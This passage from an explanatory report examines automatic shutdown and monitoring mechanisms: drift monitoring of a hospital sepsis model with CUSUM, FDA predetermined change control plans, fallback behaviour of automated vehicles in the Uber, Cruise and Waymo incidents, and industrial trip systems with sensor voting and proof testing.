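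The fallback was ordinary clinical judgement. How much a hospital loses by relying on it depends on how good the alerts were. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that pooled 18 studies, found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system than without one. The studies covered various systems in emergency departments, so the result may not apply to Epic's model on a ward. Wong and colleagues, writing before that review, thought that nobody had shown a reliable benefit from such systems. Still, a rule that automatically switched off a good alert during a pandemic could lead to deaths. A milder response would raise the threshold, so that staff received alerts only for the patients with the highest scores.

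### What a monitor could have measured

An automatic trigger would have needed some sign that the model no longer suited its patients. Engineers look for this drift in the model's inputs, its outputs, or its performance once the true outcomes are known.

Monitoring a model's inputs gives the earliest warning that it is getting worse. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that uses lactate, which doctors measure in the blood when they suspect sepsis. The model learns that patients whose doctors order the test are likely to have sepsis. If the hospital starts requiring the test more often, an order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis and the model gets worse. A monitor that counts lactate orders could catch this within days. But it would also react to changes that don't affect the model's accuracy, and it would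 miss a change in how the inputs relate to sepsis. For example, if fever becomes a sign of a different disease, the pattern of recorded temperatures may not change.

Outputs are simpler to monitor because there are fewer of them. The hospital can count alerts, or compare this week's risk scores with last month's, without knowing who had sepsis. But an increase in alerts might mean that the model has gone wrong or that patients are sicker, and in spring 2020 it could have been both.

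The hospital cares about the model's performance, but this can change too slowly for anyone to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care data from 2008–2010 on patients admitted in 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in the earlier period. In a unit with 100 admissions a month, one more missed case would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

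Even larger declines are slow to detect when a hospital has few sepsis cases. Suppose a model normally catches 70% of cases and this drops to 60%. A hospital that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 136 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it sees 20 cases a month, collecting that many takes nearly seven months.

### The CUSUM rule

A monitor also needs a rule for separating real change from ordinary variation. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment:

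S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is the latest observation, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. (The standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies.) The rule subtracts an allowance k from each observation and adds the result to a running total S. Ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel out, while a lasting increase keeps adding to the total. The total can't go below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period could push it low enough to hide a later problem.

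Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the shift one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 is a common choice for a shift of one standard deviation. After such a shift, the total rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per observation, and with h = 5 the alarm comes after about 10 observations. Detecting a shift half that size takes about 38 observations.

False alarms are much rarer. With the same settings, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 observations before a false alarm when two totals run together, one for increases and one for decreases. With the single rule above, the average is about twice as long, roughly 930. Raising h makes false alarms rarer still but delays real ones.

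These averages assume independent observations and an exactly known normal level. Hospital data usually violate both assumptions, since most of today's patients were also there yesterday and weekends differ from weekdays. More monitors also produce more false alarms. A hospital that ran a two-way CUSUM every day on each of 50 unrelated inputs would get a false alarm about every nine days, far too often for every alarm to switch off the model.

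The 24-hospital data give a rough idea of how this rule would have performed in 2020. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. Starting the total at zero in the week of the first case gives:

| Week beginning | Share with an alert | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the first case | 9.4% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
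| 7 days after | 10.6% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 14 days after | 15.2% | 14.3 | 17.2 |

The total passes 5 in the third week, so the alarm would have sounded by about day 20. Michigan paused its alerts between days 21 and 28 because nurses complained. The same calculation on the number of patients, watching for a decrease, gives an alarm a week before the first one. Using the raw number of alerts delays the alarm to a week after the first one, probably no sooner than the pause.

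The choice of signal would therefore have mattered more than automation itself. The earliest signal, a fall in the number of patients, was also the least specific. It does not directly measure the sepsis model's performance, and the same trigger might switch the model off when patient numbers fell for ordinary reasons, such as surgeons' holidays. These figures also come from pooled weekly data and a baseline of only eight weeks, and the result could have been different with Michigan's data alone.

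More fundamentally, a CUSUM on changes cannot detect a model that was poor to begin with. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a validation of the Epic model at a large academic centre found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while generating alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its score for ranking patients was 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The centre was Michigan itself, and the patients were from 2018 and 2019. If the hospital had used that period as the monitor's baseline, the poor performance would have counted as normal.

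### Why outcomes can mislead

Confirming sepsis diagnoses can take days, so a circuit breaker based on accuracy, such as one that halts the model if it misses more than a third of cases, would trip too late to change the treatment of the patients it missed.

Treatment also changes the outcomes used to judge the alerts. Suppose a hospital counts an alert as correct if the patient later goes into septic shock, and 40 of every 100 patients with alerts would do so if nobody intervened. The alerts prompt early antibiotics, which prevent 15 of those cases, so only 25 alerts in 100 count as correct. A circuit breaker set to trip below 30% would switch the model off because its alerts had helped prevent those 15 cases.

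The opposite error can make the model appear more accurate than it is. Doctors who receive an alert may order more tests and therefore find more sepsis, while mild cases among other patients go unrecorded. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns of a related feedback loop, in which a model's inputs include things clinicians do, such as checking vital signs. When a worried nurse checks more often, the risk score rises, and the model appears to have detected a problem the nurse already suspected.

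*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2024) describes a Michigan study of how much timing affects the Epic model's apparent accuracy. Among 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time, or 0.87 on the scale used for the earlier score of 0.63. That figure includes predictions from every stage of the stay, even those made when doctors already suspected sepsis and an alert was of little use. The two studies covered different patients, but the choice of which predictions to count can clearly make a mediocre model look good. A regulator that wrote an accuracy threshold into law would also have to specify which predictions count.

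A hospital can get a cleaner signal by letting the model score some patients without showing staff the result, so the score can't influence their care. Michigan did something similar before the pandemic, when the model scored all adult inpatients but generated alerts on only a few units. Permanently withholding alerts for a random group of patients would be harder to defend once there was good evidence that the alerts saved lives. An algorithm that retrained itself on its own hospital's records would also learn from the distortions that arise when scores influence care.

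### From locked algorithms to planned changes

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness usually requires a new submission. This favoured locked algorithms, and the ones the FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain its model every month might have needed 12 submissions a year.

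The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes its future changes in advance, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without asking again. Congress put the idea on a legal footing in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued its current guidance for AI devices in August 2025. The previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the same three parts in detail:

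- **Description of modifications.** This lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often, and whether people or software will put them into effect. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the criteria that a new version has to meet.
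- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to stop its sale.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and promises to keep its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained version meets both criteria, the manufacturer can release it. If the new version also predicts instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan didn't include a way to test it.

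Measuring the margin from the original device keeps small losses from adding up over several updates. The FDA recommends testing each new version against the most recent one as well.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The manufacturer also had to confirm that it performed no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

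A change control plan works much like a circuit breaker on updates. The test is the monitor, the acceptance criteria are the trigger condition, and the fallback is to keep the existing version. The FDA asks manufacturers to state that if a change fails its test for reasons they can't resolve, they will record the failure and not release the change.

The guidance covers halting a device that is already in use in less detail. It calls for manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after an update, and its sample questions include whether there will be criteria for going back to an earlier version, but it sets no threshold at which the device has to stop. Going back might not help if the cause was a change in the patients. The Epic model was outside this system because hospitals were using it without FDA authorisation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law excludes some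 software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, and that it can be hard for developers to tell whether their software is excluded.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first dated from the third quarter of 2023. For 28% of the plans, public information lacked at least one of the four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. The researchers called the low uptake a missed opportunity and said the barriers had not been identified. Some manufacturers may not expect to retrain their models often enough to make a plan worthwhile.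 *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that EU law also allows for changes specified in advance.

In principle, a plan could cover an algorithm that learns continuously. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define "guardrails" for how far the updates can go. But it says these devices are more complex, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* calls a plan "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

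As of October 2026, no device that keeps learning on its own while in use is publicly known to have FDA authorisation. One could still exist, because the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices and its public list doesn't show which of them learn after release.

### Monitoring devices instead of approving versions

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argue that the FDA's 2019 proposal and the focus on locked versus adaptive algorithms both miss the main risks of medical AI. They name three: changes in the mix of patients (covariate shift), changes in the relationship between symptoms and disease (concept drift), and instability, where a slight difference between two similar patients produces very different results. Locking the algorithm doesn't remove any of these. They propose that regulators and developers work together to continuously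 monitor how systems behave in different and changing environments.

The pandemic began a few months after their article appeared and supported much of its argument. The Epic model's alerts multiplied even though it had not retrained itself, so a rule that allowed only locked algorithms would have made no difference. The same model also works better in some hospitals than in others. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals that set out to explain why. An approval based on one group of hospitals can't show how well a model will work in the rest.

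Relying on monitoring means detecting harm only after patients have been exposed to it, whereas a review before release can prevent the exposure. The best evidence from monitoring, patient outcomes, arrives late and is distorted by treatment. Both problems are worst for rare and serious errors, where many patients could die before there are enough cases to detect a change.

Monitoring also requires skilled staff. An editorial published with the poor validation results for the Epic model argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Michigan had such researchers and a committee to act on the nurses' reports. A small rural hospital may have neither, and would see too few sepsis cases of its own to measure the model's performance.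 Manufacturers could pool data from many hospitals, but an average over all of them could hide a failure at one.

It's also unclear whether the FDA has the legal powers for continuous monitoring. Some want to give it new powers, while others consider the existing ones flexible enough, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has told the FDA to report which changes to the law, if any, it would need to oversee the performance of AI devices after release. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure that performance.

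Babic and colleagues are right that locking an algorithm doesn't make it safe, but it does make the monitoring they propose easier. If a locked model's alerts suddenly double, investigators know that something outside the model has changed. With an adaptive model, the latest update could also be the cause, and each update restarts the count of cases needed to test the model. The hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would need nearly seven months to detect the drop from 70% to 60% in a locked model. A model that updated itself every week would go through about 30 versions in that time.

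## Automated vehicles: when stopping is itself a hazard

When Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts, nurses and doctors went on treating patients as before. A car with nobody at the wheel has no human ready to take over. If its driving software stops working at 40 miles per hour, something still has to steer and brake, and the car could stop in a parking space or across a tram line. The case for mandatory breakers assumes that stopping usually does less harm than continuing. On a road, that depends on where the vehicle stops, what is around it and how many others stop at the same time.

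### The minimal risk condition

A "minimal risk condition" is the state a vehicle should end up in when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading because the risk need not be the lowest available. J3016 is also not a safety standard.

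Four kinds of event commonly trigger the manoeuvre that leads to this condition:

| Trigger | What the monitor has to detect | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operating envelope | Heavy rain, an unmapped road, the end of a motorway | The car has to notice early enough to stop while still inside |
| A fault | A missing or implausible signal from a sensor or computer | The car may need the faulty part in order to stop well |
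| A collision | Contact, and what the car hit and where | Sensors have blind spots close to the bodywork |
| No response from the driver | Hands, eyes and head movements | The driver may be asleep or ill |

A car can respond to a fault in several ways besides stopping immediately. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, defined five "degraded states", which the engineering consultancy Exponent lists in a crash investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. With a minor fault, the car worked until the end of its shift. With a more serious one, it finished the trip under tighter limits and returned for repair. The third state called for it to pull over at the roadside, and the fourth for it to slow gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. In the fifth, after losing its main driving system entirely, it stopped quickly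 in its lane. More serious faults therefore led to worse stopping places, because a car that has lost more of its abilities can reach fewer places.

### UN Regulations 157 and 185

UN Regulation 157 was the first international rule to specify such a manoeuvre for a car that drives itself. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways, where the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. It entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The amendment took effect on 4 January 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

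The car has to keep checking that the driver is available by monitoring signs such as blinking and head movements. If it detects too few, it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it has to prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins its minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt, though a severe fault allows it to begin at once. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. A separate rule allows harder braking to avoid an imminent collision.

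At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that holds its speed for those ten seconds travels 361 metres. Braking then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres (36.1² ÷ 8), so the car needs 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop. It can plan that far ahead for a motorway exit, which is on its map, but not for a sudden bank of fog.

An automated vehicle that stops may be standing in a live lane. Drivers take roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to Exponent's review of earlier research. A driver following at 130 km/h who then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 165 to 201 metres to stop. Stopping in time is feasible on a straight road if the vehicle's hazard lights are flashing, but it may not be if the vehicle is just past a bend.

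Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with a driver who can be asked to take over. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for vehicles without one. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum's experts were still changing Regulation 185's fallback requirements that month. Regulation 157 took effect seven months after adoption, and on the same schedule Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027. Regulation 157 remains in use, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain and Germany proposed changes to its safety management rules in September 2026.

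The new regulation relies heavily on a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, is meant for countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicle types in advance. It requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules should be seen as the start of a framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

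A safety case can address situations that no fixed braking limit covers, but only if somebody thinks of them. According to Koopman, after Cruise's 2023 crash the company's staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could be expected to track a pedestrian through such a collision.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.

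| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which it assumed was stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It changed the label to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It changed the label to "other" and planned to steer around her |
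| 1.2 | 43.2 | It recognised a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been. She was steadily crossing the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

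The software did not respond to the emergency between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact because Uber had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this "action suppression" because of false alarms, which could have made the car swerve or brake violently when there was no need.

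After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid a collision within the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. The software did not apply maximum braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second wait began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. Local police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Even without the wait, Uber's limits on harsh braking would have prevented the car from stopping in time. At Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the pedestrian at under 20 miles per hour. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that restriction the impact would have been at more than 30 miles per hour.

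Uber relied on the operator to intervene while the software waited, but the software did not alert her when the wait began. She had been looking down toward her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, which the NTSB found had removed a layer of protection. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

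Uber's concern about false trips was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can get hit from behind. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). The F-16's designers also preferred missed trips to false ones, but their system was a backup for a trained pilot already flying the aircraft. Uber reduced false trips by delaying its automatic response, and during the delay it relied on a person who had little to do for most of the drive. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

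### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. She landed about 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car could have avoided her by braking at that moment, but it sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the car should have treated the collision beside it as a warning.

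The car ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent traced this to two errors. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly based on which part of the car had been hit. It had lost accurate track of the pedestrian, so it used the wrong position for her and concluded that the impact was from the side. A side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop where the car stood. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software searched for a better place to stop.

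The software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because after a collision it treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a possible person. It still needed her location. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

The trusted backup in the trolley example only had to brake, so its monitor needed little more than speed and distance. Pulling over requires a short drive, which a car can't do safely without an accurate picture of its surroundings. Cruise's car used the same flawed picture for its fallback as for the driving that had just gone wrong. That picture is also least reliable just after a collision, because the person who was hit may be too close to the car for its sensors to detect.

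A much cruder monitor, a check on wheel speeds, ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. After several seconds, this mismatch put the car into a degraded state that brought it to a stop. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the unconnected order limit at Knight Capital, a check on wheel speeds can work without information about the cause of a problem.

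Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed it to clear the road quickly because of heavy criticism over stranded cars blocking traffic. If so, pressure to avoid harmful stops contributed to a much worse injury. Waiting can also do harm, particularly if the car is blocking an ambulance, but it seems worth the risk when the car may have hit a pedestrian.

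Cruise said the crash was the first in more than five million miles of driving in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian. By the 3/p rule, that mileage could have supported only the claim that such injuries happen less than about once every 1.7 million miles. It provided no evidence of what the car would do after hitting someone.

### Waymo and the power cut of December 2025

Stopping can be safe for one vehicle but cause harm when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at the dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

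Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some waited too long. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

A hypothetical example shows how sharply such a system can fail. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has ten remote assistants, who take 30 seconds to answer each request. Together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal evening each car asks for help once every four hours, so the fleet makes 200 requests an hour and cars rarely have to wait. During a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. Without queues, the fleet would make 4,800 requests an hour, four times what the assistants can handle.

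With 800 cars sharing 1,200 answers an hour, each car gets one answer every 40 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 30, so at any moment about 600 cars are blocking a road. Each car is following a sensible rule and would pass if tested alone on an ordinary day.

San Francisco had seen smaller versions of this before. Koopman cites a long line of Cruise taxis that came to a standstill in the North Beach district in August 2023, which Cruise blamed on mobile networks overloaded by a nearby festival. In both cases, the cars all depended on a shared network or pool of staff that became overloaded.

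Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. The update should reduce the queue, but it also means fewer human checks at intersections where other drivers may be confused. Waymo has therefore accepted some risk that a car will not stop for a check when it needs one, in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops. A company could also limit the damage by monitoring the whole fleet. If too many cars were waiting, the company could stop accepting passengers and send cars that were still moving to park away from the affected streets.

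### Software updates and fleet suspensions

Waymo could change the whole fleet's behaviour within days because its cars receive software updates wirelessly. Who has to approve such a change depends on the country. Where UN Regulation 156 applies, a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates. If an update affects something that authorities checked when they approved the vehicle type, the manufacturer must get that approval extended before releasing the update. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

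The United States has no comparable federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can generally send out updates without asking permission, although California requires a company to get permission before its driverless cars operate on new roads or in new conditions. Federal regulators mostly act after finding a defect. Cruise recalled 950 units after the October crash, but no cars had to be taken to a garage. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), a letter from the federal road safety agency, records that Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars wirelessly and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

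Both systems assume that software comes in identifiable versions, which a car that adjusted its own driving model on every trip would not have.

A regulator can also take a whole fleet off the road, but this shutdown power works very differently from a car stopping itself.

| | A car's own halt | California's suspension of Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A fault or a sensor reading | Officials' judgement about safety and honesty |
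| How long it takes | Seconds | 22 days after the crash |
| What stops | One car, wherever it can | All of Cruise's driverless operations in the state |
| When it ends | When the car or a person clears it | When the regulator accepts the company's corrections |

Cruise's chief executive kept the fleet running after the crash, which he described as an extremely rare event. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: that the cars were not safe for public operation, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A monitor in a car could not have detected the second. The DMV said the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended before the dragging. Cruise's lawyers concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, that connection problems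 probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but a request would not have delayed the suspension, which had no fixed end date. The order covered commercial service and driverless testing, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

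A suspension on this timescale gives a company time to bring its cars back to their depots, which avoids the danger of stopping in traffic. An order to stop every car at once would not avoid that danger and could cause gridlock like December's. A California law that took effect in July 2026 offers a better approach by letting emergency officials send a company a message marking out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

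## Industrial plant and machinery: trip systems and rules on self-changing control

Before a refinery or nuclear reactor is built, its engineers plan how it will shut down, including which valves will close, which pumps will keep running and where the leftover heat will go.

A plant's control system continuously adjusts the process to keep it near its targets. A separate protection system acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the controller can't disable it. For example, a controller might keep a chemical reactor at about 180 °C, and the protection system would shut the feed valve and turn on emergency cooling if its sensors read 210 °C. Engineers choose this limit by working back from the temperature at which the reaction would run away, allowing for sensor error and the time the valves take to move.

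Designers usually make the system trip if it loses power as well. Air pressure typically holds a feed valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air supply fails. In pressurised water reactors, the most common type of nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds.

A reactor's safe state has to include cooling, because the fuel still produces 6 or 7% of its full heat just after shutdown. At Fukushima in March 2011, the three operating reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three melted down.

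A refinery can also lose days of production to a false trip, and restarting is one of the more dangerous parts of its operation. The explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened as operators restarted a unit after maintenance.

### Proof tests and the Buncefield explosion

Like a stock market's circuit breaker, a protection system may have nothing to do for years, so technicians carry out regular proof tests to find hidden failures. If these failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and technicians test the sensor every T years and repair any fault, the chance that it is broken when a hazard arises is about

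λT/2

because a fault lasts for half the interval on average. A sensor that fails this way once in 50 years and gets a yearly test has λ = 0.02 and T = 1, so it is broken about 1% of the time. If nobody tested it for ten years, the average over that period would be about 9%.

In December 2005 the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the level got too high, but it didn't work. British safety regulators found that the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, and nobody had fitted one because the supplier had not made clear what the padlock was for. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people. The depot would have complied with a law that only required it to install a switch.

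### Voting among sensors

A 1% chance of missing a hazard is too high for many plants, so engineers install several sensors and combine their outputs by voting. Suppose each sensor has a probability p = 0.01 of missing a hazard and the same probability of giving a false alarm over some period, and that the sensors fail independently.

If either of two sensors can trip the plant, a missed trip requires both to fail, which has a probability of p², or 0.01%. But a false alarm from either one stops the plant, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)², or 1.99%. If the plant trips when any two of three sensors agree, two sensors have to be wrong for either kind of error:

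3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

| Arrangement | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Both errors are more than 30 times rarer with two-of-three voting than with one sensor, so refineries and reactors use it widely. It also lets technicians take one sensor out for testing without stopping the plant.

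### Why shared causes spoil the arithmetic

Real sensors often share a manufacturer, power supply and maintenance crew. If a technician calibrates all three with the same faulty instrument, all three will give wrong readings. Testing all three on the same day also increases the average chance of a missed trip, from 0.03% to 0.04%, because the chance of a hidden failure then rises in all of them together until the next test.

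Engineers often allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of failures affects every sensor at once. With two-of-three voting, the chance of a missed trip is then roughly

βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Missed trip, any two of three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 100% | 1% |

When β is 10%, shared failures cause about four-fifths of the missed trips. Adding sensors can't remove these failures, so even a hundred sensors would miss the hazard at least 0.1% of the time.

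For monitors that rely on machine learning, β could be much higher. Three networks trained on the same pictures lack examples of the same rare hazards, and they may all have learned the same misleading cue, like the snow behind the bears. Having separate teams build them may not help much. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. If half of all failures are shared, a vote among three networks only halves the error rate of a single network. If the networks also keep learning from the same plant, bad data can corrupt all three.

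A second monitor helps more if it measures a different quantity from the first. For example, a neural network that looks for flames in camera images could work alongside a heat sensor with a fixed limit. The heat sensor may miss a small or distant fire, but it isn't affected by gaps in the network's training images.

### IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the basic standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that rarely have to act, SIL 1 requires a failure probability below 1 in 10 each time the function is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The two-of-three arrangement with independent sensors has a failure probability of 0.03%, which is within the SIL 3 limit of 0.1%. With a β of 10% it reaches only SIL 2, even before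 engineers count failures in the logic and valves.

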